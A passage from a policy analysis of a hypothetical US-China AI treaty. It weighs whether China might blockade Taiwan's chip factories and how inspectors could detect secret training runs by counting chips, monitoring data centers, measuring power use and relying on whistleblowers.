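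In a September 2026 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, Hsiao puts even more weight on politics, arguing that the AI race has changed Taiwan's importance much less for Beijing than for Washington. Xi wanted the island long before large language models became well known. When President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, Xi called Taiwan the most important issue between the two countries and warned of a conflict if they mishandled it. Hsiao also points out that if Beijing were planning to seize TSMC's factories, it would be unlikely to be considering a ban on Chinese companies using them.

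That is a convincing argument against a plan to capture the factories, but it does not count against a plan to deny them to the United States. If anything, China would lose less by blockading Taiwan if it no longer bought chips there.

Defense Priorities, a Washington think tank that favors military restraint, argued in 2022 that chips were both a weak motive for attacking Taiwan and a weak deterrent. China could not run captured factories without American, Dutch and Japanese supplies. If Beijing thought unification was slipping away, it would accept enormous economic losses, so the loss of some chips would not deter it. A government that cared about the chips would wait until it could make its own.

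The analysis predates the current AI race. It treats a chip shortage as a side effect of a conflict and does not consider a blockade meant to cause a shortage. But it does offer a relevant warning that if Washington responds to the danger by building up its forces near Taiwan, Beijing may see its chances getting worse and act sooner. The factories in Arizona could have a similar effect.

### How fast American production is growing

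TSMC's first Arizona factory is increasing output and already contributes to profits, as Chen (2026) reports in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*. It makes 4-nanometer chips, the same type as many of Nvidia's AI processors. The second factory should begin mass production of more advanced 3-nanometer chips in the third quarter of 2027, and the third should start receiving equipment that September.

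On December 4, 2026, TSMC broke ground on a fifth Arizona factory, which has no public production start date, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). The company plans to spend $265 billion in the United States. EconoTimes' *TSMC Breaks Ground on Fifth Arizona Phase in $265 Billion Expansion* (2026) puts the eventual total at six to more than ten factories, plus packaging plants and a research center.

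In July 2025 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that TSMC's Arizona site met just 7 percent of American demand for chips (TrendForce, *TSMC’s Arizona Fab Reportedly Meets Only 7% of U.S. Chip Demand*, 2025). Both production and demand have grown since then. The Stimson Center, another Washington think tank, doubts that American factories will keep up with demand or replace Taiwan's in the foreseeable future.

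TSMC is also expanding faster at home than abroad. It plans to add 13 factories and packaging plants in Taiwan over the next few years and five or six overseas, according to *台积电法说会* (Zhang 2026), a report on the company's October earnings call. The United States could therefore make far more chips in 2030 than it does now and still depend on Taiwan.

Domino Theory reports that most chips made in Arizona still have to go back to Taiwan for testing and advanced packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory, and expects this to continue for several years. Until it ends, a blockade would also interrupt the supply of many American-made chips.

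### How soon a blockade would slow AI

Epoch AI estimates that factories make the processor for an AI chip about 16 weeks before the chip ships and package it about eight weeks before. If China blocked chip exports from Taiwan, new supplies would end almost at once, apart from whatever was already abroad. If it allowed exports but kept materials from reaching the factories, deliveries might continue for two to four months.

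Existing data centers would keep running in either case. The five largest designers of AI chips had shipped roughly 20 million of them by late 2025, according to an Epoch AI overview. American companies have far more computing capacity than Chinese ones, and could move chips from serving customers to training new models.

The damage would therefore build up gradually. If American compute would otherwise have doubled every year and a blockade stopped all growth, the United States would have about 71 percent of its expected compute after six months, 50 percent after one year, and 25 percent after two years. Scher and colleagues note that AI chips typically last only a few years, so a long blockade would eventually shrink the existing stock too.

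This makes a blockade a poor way to stop an American project that is six months from success. It would also be a poor way to stop one that is ten years off, because other countries could replace the lost factories by then. (Defense Priorities cites a 2021 industry estimate that this would take at least three years and $350 billion.) A blockade over AI would make most sense to Chinese leaders who expected the United States to gain a decisive advantage in roughly one to five years.

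A blockade would not by itself put China ahead of the United States in chips. China produced about 160,000 chips comparable to Nvidia's best in 2025, compared with about four million from the United States, according to Domino Theory. If China doubled its output every year, its annual output would still take nearly five years to reach the American figure for 2025. A blockade could stop the American lead from growing, but it would have to last for years to erase that lead.

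### An illustration

The following example uses invented numbers to show how a treaty might change Beijing's decision. It does not indicate how likely a blockade is.

Suppose Beijing values waiting at 100 if the United States gains no decisive lead, and at 20 if the United States does gain one. Suppose it values a blockade at 60, after accounting for the economic damage, the risk of war and the chance that American AI would advance anyway.

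Without a treaty, Beijing sees a 60 percent chance of a decisive American lead. Waiting is worth 20 if that happens and 100 if it doesn't, so its expected value is 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 100, or 52, and the blockade looks better.

A treaty that limits American AI gives Beijing a strong reason to wait. The treaty cuts the chance to 20 percent, which raises the value of waiting to 84. China would also lose the treaty's benefits if it imposed a blockade, which lowers the blockade's value by 15, to 45.

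Then Chinese intelligence reports that the Americans may be cheating, and Beijing raises its estimate of the danger to 55 percent, which lowers the value of waiting to 56. Waiting is still better than a blockade, which is worth 45 while the treaty is in force. But if the treaty has lapsed, China has no treaty benefits left to lose, so a blockade is worth 60 again, more than waiting.

| Situation | Chance of a decisive American lead | Value of waiting | Value of a blockade | Better choice for Beijing |
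|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treaty | 60% | 52 | 60 | Blockade |
| Treaty that Beijing trusts | 20% | 84 | 45 | Wait |
| Treaty in force, cheating suspected | 55% | 56 | 45 | Wait |
| Treaty lapsed, suspicion remains | 55% | 56 | 60 | Blockade |

The treaty makes Beijing less afraid of what waiting will bring, and it penalizes Beijing if it acts. In the example, the reduced fear matters more than twice as much as the penalty, adding 32 to the value of waiting while the penalty takes 15 off the value of a blockade. But the reduction in fear depends on what Beijing believes, and one alarming report removes 28 of the 32.

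Without the penalty, a blockade is Beijing's better choice whenever it sees more than a 50 percent chance of a decisive American lead. The penalty raises that threshold to about 69 percent. A penalty of a little over 8 would have been enough to prevent the blockade at the start, even if the treaty had not reduced Beijing's fear.

But a penalty of this size would not always deter a blockade. If Beijing became 80 percent sure that the United States was about to gain a decisive lead, waiting would be worth 36, and the penalty would have to be above 24 to deter it.

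The example leaves out one point in the treaty's favor. A blockade is worth 60 to Beijing partly because it would slow American AI. If a treaty is already slowing it, a blockade adds less, so its value should fall as long as Beijing believes the Americans are complying.

### What could make a blockade more costly

A blockade would bring sanctions, lost trade and the risk of war with or without a treaty, so the 60 in the example already includes them. The penalty of 15 has to come from something the treaty adds.

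To deter a blockade, the treaty must also make China lose benefits if it imposes one. A treaty that only limits training does not forbid a blockade, so China could blockade Taiwan and still claim to comply fully. An explicit clause about Taiwan would forbid it, but Beijing regards the island as part of China and would almost certainly refuse to sign. A more realistic treaty might let each party suspend benefits if another party disrupted the supply of chips anywhere.

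*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an agreement to control advanced chips, modeled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and predicts that countries would take part to keep getting the chips. Scher and colleagues similarly think one reason to join their coalition would be the ability to make and own chips without provoking other countries.

If China's share of the chips came from Taiwan, a blockade that shut down the factories would cut off China's supply too. This penalty is more believable than most because no government would have to decide to impose it.

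However, both sides have been moving away from the trade that this penalty requires. In November 2025 China banned American AI chips from state-funded data centers, Domino Theory reports, and some Chinese commentators call such chips "sugar-coated bullets." American rules for selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China require buyers to disclose their cloud customers to Washington. In June 2026 Taiwan was considering much stricter limits on AI chip sales to China, according to Taipei Times' *Taiwan mulls curbs on AI chip exports to China* (2026).

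Beijing could also stockpile chips before a blockade and use them for years. Chip factories would be even worse for Washington. Scher and colleagues would be especially concerned if a country joined the agreement, built up its own chip industry and then withdrew. The safest arrangement for Washington would be to rent China computing time in a third country, because the owner could switch it off within minutes. But Beijing already dislikes revealing its chip purchases and would probably dislike this more.

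In the scenario by Scher and Thiergart, China might receive older American models or part of the economic gains from AI. Once China has a copy of a model, nobody can take it back, so the copy would reward China for signing but give it no reason to stay in the treaty. Regular payments, or access to models that run on American servers, would give China more reason to stay because they can be cut off.

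The US threat to stop the payments is easy to believe, because stopping them would save the United States money. The promise to keep paying is less credible, because Congress would have to approve large transfers to China every year, and Beijing would know that the next election could end them.

Bloomberg Economics estimates that a war over Taiwan would cut output in the first year by 11 percent in China and 6.6 percent in the United States (Insurance Journal, 2026). A blockade that didn't lead to war would presumably do less damage, but broad sanctions could still hurt China badly.

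Collins and Erickson doubt that Washington and its allies would go through with them. They wrote that more than a year after Russia invaded Ukraine, American policymakers had avoided serious sanctions on Russian oil for fear of the effects at home, and that TSMC matters several times more to the world economy than Russian oil.

In *The Chain of Peace*, Pham and Scholten (2026) think China's dependence on ASML might deter a war over Taiwan, because the most advanced chip factories can't operate without machines that only this Dutch company makes. That is a good reason for China not to seize TSMC, but a weaker reason not to blockade the island, since the Dutch government already keeps ASML's best machines out of China.

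*The Closing Window* (2026) argues that leaders frightened enough to restrain their own AI would probably be frightened enough to enforce an AI agreement on other countries. That is plausible for secret training but less so for a blockade, which slows AI down. A president who had signed the treaty out of fear of superintelligence might be furious about a blockade of Taiwan without seeing it as an AI emergency.

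Most of the threat of sanctions over a blockade exists without a treaty. A treaty could add to it by committing Japan, South Korea and European countries in advance to impose sanctions.

If China imposed a blockade, the United States could stop observing the treaty and develop AI as fast as its existing chips allowed. This is the easiest threat to believe, because Washington would need no allies to carry it out and many Americans would demand it anyway.

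How strongly the treaty would deter a blockade depends on how many chips the United States already has. If the treaty had let large data centers keep running under inspection, the United States could do a great deal of training after a blockade before the chip shortage hurt. But those chips would also make a sudden American breakout more dangerous, so the treaty would reassure Beijing less. A treaty that removed most of the chips would reassure Beijing more while it lasted, but would be a weaker deterrent to a blockade.

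This penalty also shrinks when Beijing suspects the United States of cheating, because a rival can't be released from limits it is already ignoring. In the example, after the intelligence report, waiting was worth 56 and a blockade was worth 60 before the penalty, so the penalty had to be more than 4 to deter a blockade. If 12 of the original 15 came from the threat that the United States would be released from the limits, and Beijing now believed it was already ignoring them, the penalty would fall to 3. A blockade would then be worth 57, and China would have a reason to impose one even though the treaty was still in force.

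The safest penalties are therefore those that work whether or not China trusts American AI companies. Cutting off rented computing time or regular payments would meet that condition, but the two governments would find those benefits the hardest to agree on.

### How time changes the decision

As the factories in Arizona grow, a blockade should become less useful to China. Suppose its value in the example falls by 5 a year, from 60 now to 55 in a year and 50 in two years. Without a treaty, waiting is worth 52, so a blockade is the better choice for China now and in a year, but not in two years.

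On these numbers, a temporary treaty could deter a blockade even after it collapsed, provided it lasted until the United States depended less on Taiwan. If it collapsed after six months amid suspicions of cheating, the blockade would be worth 57.5 and waiting 56, so the blockade would still be the better choice. If it collapsed after a full year, the blockade would be worth 55 and waiting would be better, even with no penalty left.

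But China's own chip industry is growing. Domino Theory cites one analyst's claim that Huawei aims for 70 percent self-sufficiency by 2028. A blockade would hurt China less as it came to need less from Taiwan and its suppliers. If this added 5 a year to the blockade's value, it would cancel out the effect of the American factories, and Beijing would have as much reason to act in 2030 as it does now. Defense Priorities expected that if China cared about chips, it would wait until it was less dependent on Taiwan's.

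Beijing would also see that a delay helps the United States. During the treaty, TSMC would finish more Arizona factories and their packaging plants, and one of China's strongest means of pressure would lose its value. Chinese negotiators might ask for something in return, such as limits on American chip production, but Washington would be reluctant to agree because the factories are its main protection.

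If the United States could make its own AI chips, it would lose less in a blockade and might be less willing to risk a war to break one. Domino Theory warns that moving production abroad could embolden Beijing by making the loss of Taiwan's factories tolerable. Factories outside Taiwan that weaken China's AI motive for a blockade could therefore also make a blockade over unification less risky for Beijing. If Beijing's main motive is political, as nearly everyone who has studied the question thinks, the second effect could be larger.

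### Blockades that are not about AI

A 2005 Chinese law calls for force if Taiwan moves toward independence or peaceful unification becomes impossible. A Chinese leader who believed either was happening might order a blockade even if AI did not exist, and no limit on AI training would change that leader's mind.

In the example, suppose a declaration of independence made a blockade worth 120 to Beijing. The treaty's penalty would reduce this to 105, still more than the 100 that waiting would be worth if the United States had no chance of gaining a decisive lead.

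Politics and AI could also combine to cause a blockade, which is what Powers-Riggs and Bresnick fear most. Suppose that frustration over Taiwan raised the value of a blockade from 60 to 80. A treaty that Beijing trusted would still prevent the blockade, since waiting would be worth 84 and a blockade 65. If Beijing came to suspect cheating, the value of waiting would fall to 56 and a blockade would become the better choice, even with the treaty still in force. The more Beijing wants a blockade for other reasons, the less bad news about AI it takes to trigger one.

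An AI treaty can remove only the part of the blockade risk that comes from AI. If the chance of a blockade over the next decade were 10 percent, and nine-tenths of that risk came from politics alone, even a perfect treaty would lower the chance only to 9 percent. AI's share of the risk would be larger if Chinese leaders came to expect a decisive American lead, and a treaty would be most useful then.

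If China blockaded Taiwan, Washington might not know whether the motive was Taiwanese separatism or US export controls on chips. Trump and Xi met in South Korea in 2025 for a summit that included discussion of AI chips. The next day, the Chinese embassy announced that Chinese satellites could observe the science park where TSMC has its headquarters. The embassy addressed the message to Taiwanese "separatist forces," but Domino Theory interprets it as a warning about export controls as well.

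This uncertainty makes a treaty hard to draft. If any blockade automatically ended the treaty, a blockade over Taiwanese independence would also restart the AI race, just when the two navies were closest to fighting. If the treaty stayed in force during a blockade, China could cut off Taiwan's chip exports and still keep the treaty's benefits.

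## Detecting secret training by tracking chips

In the Taiwan example, one report of possible American cheating undid most of the reassurance the treaty had given Beijing. A false report would do less harm if Beijing could check it. Both governments would also cheat less if they expected inspectors to catch them.

An outsider cannot watch a training run, because it is arithmetic inside a computer. The chips are easier to track because they are expensive, come from a small number of factories, and have to work together in large numbers to train a frontier model. Scher and colleagues therefore propose that governments locate existing chips, track new ones as factories make them, and monitor what they compute. Governments would also have to search for undeclared sites. The evidence on how well this would work consists mainly of engineering estimates, with some from past arms control and from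 efforts to catch electricity thieves.

### What a forbidden run needs

During training, an H100 performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, roughly 40 percent of its peak speed. At that rate, a run of 10^24 FLOP, the most that MIRI's draft would allow, takes about 29,000 chip-days. A developer with 1,000 chips would need a month, and one with 16 chips would need five years.

*Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) estimates that an H100 and its share of the server use about 1 kilowatt in practice, and adds 60 percent for cooling. By that estimate, 1,000 chips draw about 1.6 megawatts, while the largest AI sites draw hundreds of megawatts.

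| H100s | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Largest run in a year | Power, with cooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 2 × 10^23 FLOP | 26 kilowatts |
| 100 | 9½ months | 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 160 kilowatts |
| 1,000 | 1 month | 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP | 1.6 megawatts |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP | 16 megawatts |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP | 160 megawatts |

The training times could be shorter. Newer chips are faster, and Parshall assumes less precise arithmetic, which roughly doubles an H100's speed. A developer could also split a run among several sites, so the total number of chips a government can hide matters more than the size of any one building.

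Inspectors would have to account for all but about 79 H100s to rule out a secret training run of 10^24 FLOP within a year. The world has around 20 million AI chips, so a count that accurate is unlikely. However, a secret run just over the limit would be small by today's standards and would probably not worry a defense ministry much. The ministry would worry far more about a run large enough to overtake everyone else, which would take thousands of chips or more, at least until better algorithms made smaller runs more powerful.

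### Counting the chips

Each government would first declare every AI chip in its territory, with its owner and location. Inspectors would then visit the declared sites and compare a random sample of chips with the list. If a site declared 10,000 chips and 100 were missing, checking about 300 would give inspectors a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing. If only 10 were missing, they would have to check about 2,600 for the same chance.

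Scher and Thiergart think governments could set up a register and start inspections in less than a year. They have low confidence in most of their estimates, which assume the kind of political will the United States had after the September 11 attacks.

Chips could leave a site between visits, so inspectors would also want cameras inside and joint control of the gates. START, the 1991 treaty that cut American and Soviet nuclear arsenals, set a precedent by letting each side monitor the gates of certain missile plants. Scher and Thiergart expect the equivalent for data centers to take up to two years. Ordinary serial numbers would not stop a determined government from substituting other chips, and building hard-to-copy identities into the chips would take one to three years.

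These checks would catch a false count at a declared site, but not a site that the government left off its list. For that, inspectors need independent evidence of how many chips the country has, mostly from sales records. Suppose manufacturers had sold a country a million H100s, its government declared 930,000, and owners could prove that they had scrapped 40,000. The 30,000 chips unaccounted for could complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP in a day. Inspectors could therefore estimate how much secret training was possible before they found any undeclared site.

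New chips should be easier to count than old ones. According to Scher and Thiergart, fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced AI chips, and inspectors could be watching them within a year, recording each chip as it left. Every later owner would document the chip's movements until it was destroyed. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) consider a secret factory for frontier chips infeasible for at least the next few years. They add in *How to Catch a GPU* that only three companies make the fast memory these chips need.

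If production tracking worked, no new chips could reach a hidden site, and those already there would wear out and fall behind newer chips. The search for undeclared chips would therefore matter most when the treaty began.

### Gathering the chips in fewer places

MIRI's draft requires moving all but the smallest groups of chips into monitored data centers, which would give inspectors fewer buildings to visit. Owners could still use their chips remotely, and in an emergency an operator could cut the power to thousands of chips at once.

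Moving so many chips into large data centers would require no new technology, but it would be slow and expensive. Scher and Thiergart suggest that governments start early by offering tax breaks or cheap computing to universities and small companies that put their chips in these centers. They also advise against building AI data centers inside sensitive military facilities, where inspections would be much harder to arrange.

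The draft would leave groups of up to 16 chips unmonitored. One such group could do little alone, but several might be used together. Normally all the chips training a model sit in one building and exchange updates after every step. In distributed training, each group trains its own copy of the model for many steps before exchanging results with the others, so the groups can be far apart.

MIRI's draft would make this harder by also limiting the memory of each unmonitored group, which has to hold a full copy of the model. Parshall calculates that a run of 10^26 FLOP finished within two years would need about 130 groups of 16 chips without the memory limit and 300 with it. For 10^27 FLOP, the limit would raise the number from about 1,300 to 34,000. It would therefore add little difficulty to a modest secret run but a great deal to one at the frontier.

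### Checking what the chips compute

At a monitored data center, inspectors have to make sure that nobody is training a forbidden model. This is difficult because training a model and running a finished one use much the same arithmetic. Scher and Thiergart give rough estimates of how long each kind of check would take to design and introduce:

| Check | What it would catch | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
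| Switching chips off | Any use of them | Under 1 year |
| Limiting data traffic between groups of chips | Runs that need many groups | Under 1 year |
| Keeping detailed logs | Little alone, but other checks need them | Under 1 year |
| Letting inspectors read the code | Forbidden training on declared chips | 1–2 years |
| Measuring power use and network traffic | Departures from approved work | 1–3 years |
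| Re-running samples of declared work | False descriptions of that work | 1–5 years |
| Locating chips by signal timing | Chips that have left their declared site | 2–4 years |
| Fitting tamper-proof devices to chips | Forbidden work, even at an unknown site | 2–5 years |

Limits on data traffic look like the best of the quick options. Chips answering a question may send out only text, but groups of chips training a model together have to exchange adjustments to billions of weights. Scher and Thiergart would let groups of perhaps 128 chips communicate freely among themselves but send very little data to chips outside the group. Inspectors could enforce this with existing network equipment, cameras and visits, without seeing any code.

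But a single group of 128 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP in about seven and a half months. Under MIRI's limit, the groups would have to be much smaller, or inspectors would need a second check. The restriction could also block legitimate work with images and video, and better methods of distributed training might defeat it.

Inspectors can test whether an operator's account of its work is true by re-running parts of the training. The operator logs the data and settings for each training run and regularly saves a copy of the weights. Inspectors choose a stretch between two saved copies, repeat it, and check whether they get nearly the same weights. They need much less compute than the operator because they repeat only samples of the training. Each run also has to start from random weights that inspectors can reproduce. Otherwise, an operator could present one long run as several short ones.

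The inspectors' computers would handle some of the operator's most valuable secrets, so both governments would have to trust the machines, but either might suspect that the other had tampered with the chips. Scher and Thiergart estimate that building a data center that both trust would take one to six years.

A successful re-run shows that the operator did the work it declared, but the operator might have done other work too. Inspectors therefore have to compare the declared work with everything the chips could have done. A site with 10,000 H100s has 3.65 million chip-days a year, and a run of 10^24 FLOP would use 0.8 percent of them. To rule out such a run, inspectors would have to account for more than 99 percent of the site's capacity, or more than 99.9 percent at a site with 100,000 chips.

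Accounting on its own is unlikely to be that precise. Chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, and in one of Scher and Thiergart's examples the chips do 50 percent more work than the operator declares. A looser treaty would be easier to check this way, because a run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 80 percent of a year's capacity at the 10,000-chip site, which would be hard to explain as an accounting error.

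Power measurements could help inspectors detect secret training. Inspectors would read an operator's code, record how much power the chips used while running it, and then look for departures from that pattern. They would have to read the code again whenever the work changed significantly.

The most ambitious checks rely on the chips themselves. A chip could show roughly where it was by replying to servers in known places, because the time each reply takes limits how far away the chip can be. A secure processor beside the chip could record what the chip computed or block forbidden work. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could develop one version of such a device in under two years and fit it to existing chips, though mass production would take longer.

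In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues are cautious about relying on security features inside the chips. They point out that a graduate student with a laptop once broke a certified Intel security module. If the features in today's chips proved unsafe, replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification: security features in chips, devices that sample the data passing between chips, sensors that measure power use and similar quantities, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. In principle, each could verify an agreement by itself, and together they could compensate for one another's failures. But governments could probably circumvent the first three until engineers make substantial progress on them. Most of that engineering work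 had received little attention by early 2025, and the research grants that Baker and colleagues list total less than $15 million.

Their optimism about the longer term also applies to looser limits than MIRI's, because they consider only work that occupies thousands of chips for several months. For example, 5,000 H100s running for three months would do about 16 times as much training as MIRI's draft permits.

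If a treaty began in 2027, inspectors would have to rely mostly on cameras, network limits and their own presence in the building. Scher and colleagues therefore propose giving them continuous physical access until better devices are ready.

### Searching for undeclared sites

Satellites can find large data centers without the other government's help. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that detection becomes reliable at about 10 megawatts, the power used by roughly 6,000 to 10,000 H100 chips. They cite a test in which an automated classifier identified every data center above that size and missed all four smaller ones. The sample was small, and intelligence agencies may do better than a public project.

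Cooling equipment reveals a large site. Ten thousand H100s fit into a building of about 2,000 square meters but need an array of cooling towers, and only about 3 percent of American commercial buildings below 18,500 square meters have even one. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit into a shipping container.

These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten think a government that tried could hide even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though the upper end would be difficult.

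Electricity use might reveal some of the sites that satellites miss. Koopmanschap and Barten doubt this because 100 chips use about as much power as a mid-sized business, and there are millions of those. Parshall is more hopeful because AI training runs day and night, while most businesses use far less power when they are closed. Among measured buildings with an average load above 50 kilowatts, only 0.8 percent had such steady demand.

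Power companies have already found hidden loads this small. By the early 2010s, illegal cannabis farms in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year. Parshall estimates that there were about 4,000 farms at the peak, each using about as much power as 16 AI chips. The local utility compared the power entering each part of its network with the power recorded by customers' meters, and cut the theft by more than 80 percent. This is good evidence that a willing utility can find small sites, but a utility would presumably be unwilling if its own government were running the secret project.

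Even an honest utility could not detect a few chips at a site that uses much more electricity for other purposes. Parshall estimates that 235,000 American sites could conceal a 16-chip group this way. If a secret run of 10^26 FLOP was spread over about 130 of them, Parshall calculates that inspectors could make fewer than 3,000 random visits a year and have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one group within two years. For a run of 10^25 FLOP, spread over 13 sites, the same chance would require about 24,000 visits a year, which is fewer than the 30,000 that the US workplace safety agency carries out.

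By the same method, a run of 10^24 FLOP would need only two such sites, and finding one of them would take about 91,000 visits a year. Random inspections are therefore best at catching the largest runs, which matter most, but are impractical for catching a run that barely exceeds MIRI's limit.

The 95 percent target may also be too low. Under the rule Parshall uses, a rational government cheats only if its chance of getting caught is below gain ÷ (gain + penalty). If the gain equals the penalty, a 50 percent chance of detection is enough to deter cheating. If a secret lead in AI is worth 99 times as much as the penalty, inspectors need a 99 percent chance of detecting it.

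Governments can also look for purchases of chips, cooling equipment and other parts, which requires no new technology. This should catch a project that is still buying parts, but one that uses chips its owners already had would leave much less evidence.

People who know about a secret project may be the best source of evidence about it. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta 529 to Llama 3 and Google 1,254 to Gemini. If each of 287 people independently had a 1 percent chance of telling inspectors about a violation, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 94 percent. With 30 people it would be 26 percent, and a government could choose those 30 for their loyalty. AI may also reduce the number of engineers a project needs, though somebody would still have to maintain the hardware.

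Whistleblower programs could start almost immediately. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors meet employees regularly and in person, which would make it harder for a government to silence anyone. They also suggest anonymous reporting and financial rewards. These measures might work well at an American company, where unhappy employees already talk to journalists, but an engineer on a secret Chinese military project would take a much greater risk by reporting it.

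### Inspecting a suspicious site

A satellite image or a tip from an employee can only raise a suspicion. To resolve it, a government could ask for a challenge inspection, in which inspectors visit a suspected site at short notice. This needs no new technology, but the other government must let the inspectors in.

MIRI's draft bans large unmonitored groups of chips, so inspectors would only have to find the chips, not prove that anyone had trained a forbidden model. This is a great advantage, because 10,000 chips could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in three days, probably before any inspector arrived, but the chips might still be there a week later. Ten thousand H100s fill 1,250 standard servers, and a government that removed them in a hurry would probably leave power and cooling equipment behind.

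Challenge inspections are much less useful for small sites, because there may be no clue to prompt an inspection. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) likewise concludes that governments would probably know about all large chip clusters but might miss small secret ones.

For this reason, Scher and Thiergart put more weight on tracking chips than on finding data centers. A search becomes less reliable as sites get smaller, and finding nothing is only weak evidence that no hidden sites exist. A count of chips works equally well whether the missing ones are in one building or a hundred. But it requires knowing how many chips each country started with, and that is much harder to establish for one of the United States and China than for the other.

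### How many chips are uncounted

Koopmanschap and Barten use estimates by Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch attributed another 1.12 million to China and the remaining 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. A chip's owner may be known even when its location is not, and the large data centers that Epoch has identified house only about 15 percent of the total.

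Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the others, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. If each matched an H100, these chips could together do 10^24 FLOP in about 40 minutes. They would also draw 1.6 gigawatts, so nobody could hide them all in one place, but there is a danger that someone could hide a small fraction of them.

Most chips that American companies own should be fairly easy to trace. Large public companies have auditors, lenders and suppliers, and Washington could require them by law to report their chips. Smaller owners would be harder to trace because there are so many of them. Beijing would probably worry most about chips belonging to the American military and intelligence agencies, which do not publish what they own.

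The American stock is so large that even a small counting error would matter. One percent of the 15.7 million traced chips is 157,000, enough to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about 18 days. Not all of those chips are American, but Beijing would still need a very accurate count before it could feel safe.

The estimate for China is much smaller and much less certain. It does not distinguish chips that China made from those it bought legally or smuggled in. Domino Theory's figure of about 160,000 chips for Chinese production in 2025 would account for only a seventh of the 1.12 million, though the two figures may not count the same kinds of chips.

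Epoch's estimate of the Chinese total could be too low because of smuggling. A smuggler's paperwork shows a buyer in another country, so Epoch may have counted some smuggled chips under other owners. If all of the roughly one million untraceable chips were also in China, the total would be about 2.1 million, though that is an extreme case.

Smuggled chips would also be hard to get declared, because their owners would have to admit to having chips that American law barred them from buying. Washington might have to offer an amnesty to get an honest declaration. For chips made in China, American inspectors would need access to the factories and their production records. They could check those records against purchases of foreign memory, as long as Chinese chipmakers depended on it.

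A 5 percent error in the figure of 1.12 million would be 56,000 chips, enough to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 52 days. Washington could therefore tolerate a larger percentage error than Beijing could, but it would have much poorer records to count from.

One of Plan A's authors estimates that either country could secretly divert about 0.5 percent of the world's compute, which would be roughly 100,000 chips today. Those chips could do 10^26 FLOP in a month. Satellites would probably find them in a single building, and might still find them if the government split them among ten sites. If it split them among a hundred, each site would have about 1,000 chips, and inspectors would probably have to rely on the chip count, power records or an informer.

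## What chip tracking misses, and what inspections reveal

Even if inspectors found every chip in both countries, they would know only how much computing power each country had. The quality of the models trained on those chips also depends on methods and data, which keep improving. To follow those improvements, inspectors would have to monitor researchers, code and experiments, which would give them access to some of the most valuable secrets that companies and governments hold.

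### How fast a fixed cap loosens

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from February 2026, gives a best guess that the compute needed to train a model of a given ability falls tenfold each year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. At the tenfold rate, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP three years from now would be as good as one trained with 10^27 FLOP today.

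Other estimates vary even more. *The Closing Window* cites a range from threefold to sixtyfold a year, with the high figure coming from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. Researchers usually compare how much compute models of similar ability took, but there are few such models, and developers often keep the compute figures secret. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) got results from twofold to 400-fold this way, with a median of about tenfold, and calls the method "quite unreliable."

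| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Source of the figure | What a 10^24 FLOP run would match after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | Low end of Epoch AI's range | 8 × 10^24 FLOP today |
| 3-fold | Low end of the range in *The Closing Window* | 2.7 × 10^25 |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI's best guess | 10^27 |
| 50-fold | High end of Epoch AI's range | 1.3 × 10^29 |
| 60-fold | MIRI's high estimate | 2.2 × 10^29 |

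According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If methods and data improve tenfold a year, a cap on compute alone would not limit the larger source of progress.

But progress would probably slow under a cap, because some improvements help large training runs more than small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured gains from 2017 to 2023 to two changes of this kind. One was the switch from the LSTM, an older type of network, to the transformer, which modern language models use. The other was a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. In the paper's experiments, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM was about sixfold at 10^15 FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10^16. Developers who could not train larger models would miss further gains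 of this kind.

Epoch AI calculates that these results imply a gain of about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, after three years a run at the cap would be equivalent to about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. But the experiments used at most 10^18 FLOP, and the paper extrapolates from them to runs 100,000 times larger.

Improvements in data would be harder to stop. Epoch AI thinks they may account for most of the recent progress, partly because developers now use strong models to teach weaker ones. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 percent of its teacher's ability with 3 percent of the training compute. Companies could continue this practice under a treaty that let them keep running their best existing models. If a treaty capped compute but left research alone, a gain of between tenfold and a thousandfold in three years seems a fair guess.

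A cap that loosens equally for both countries does not shift power between them. But it brings both closer to the kind of AI they signed the treaty to avoid, and it makes hidden chips more useful. At the tenfold rate, the 16 H100s that MIRI's draft leaves unmonitored could, three years from now, spend a year training a model to match a run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP today. To keep permitted models from improving, the parties would have to lower the cap to 10^21 FLOP, which the same 16 chips could reach in about two days. (Both figures assume that small runs gain as much as large ones.)

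A secret advance in training methods would shift power between the two countries, and counting chips would not reveal it. A country whose methods were a year ahead could get as much from a legal training run as its rival could from one ten times over the cap.

### Checking limits on research

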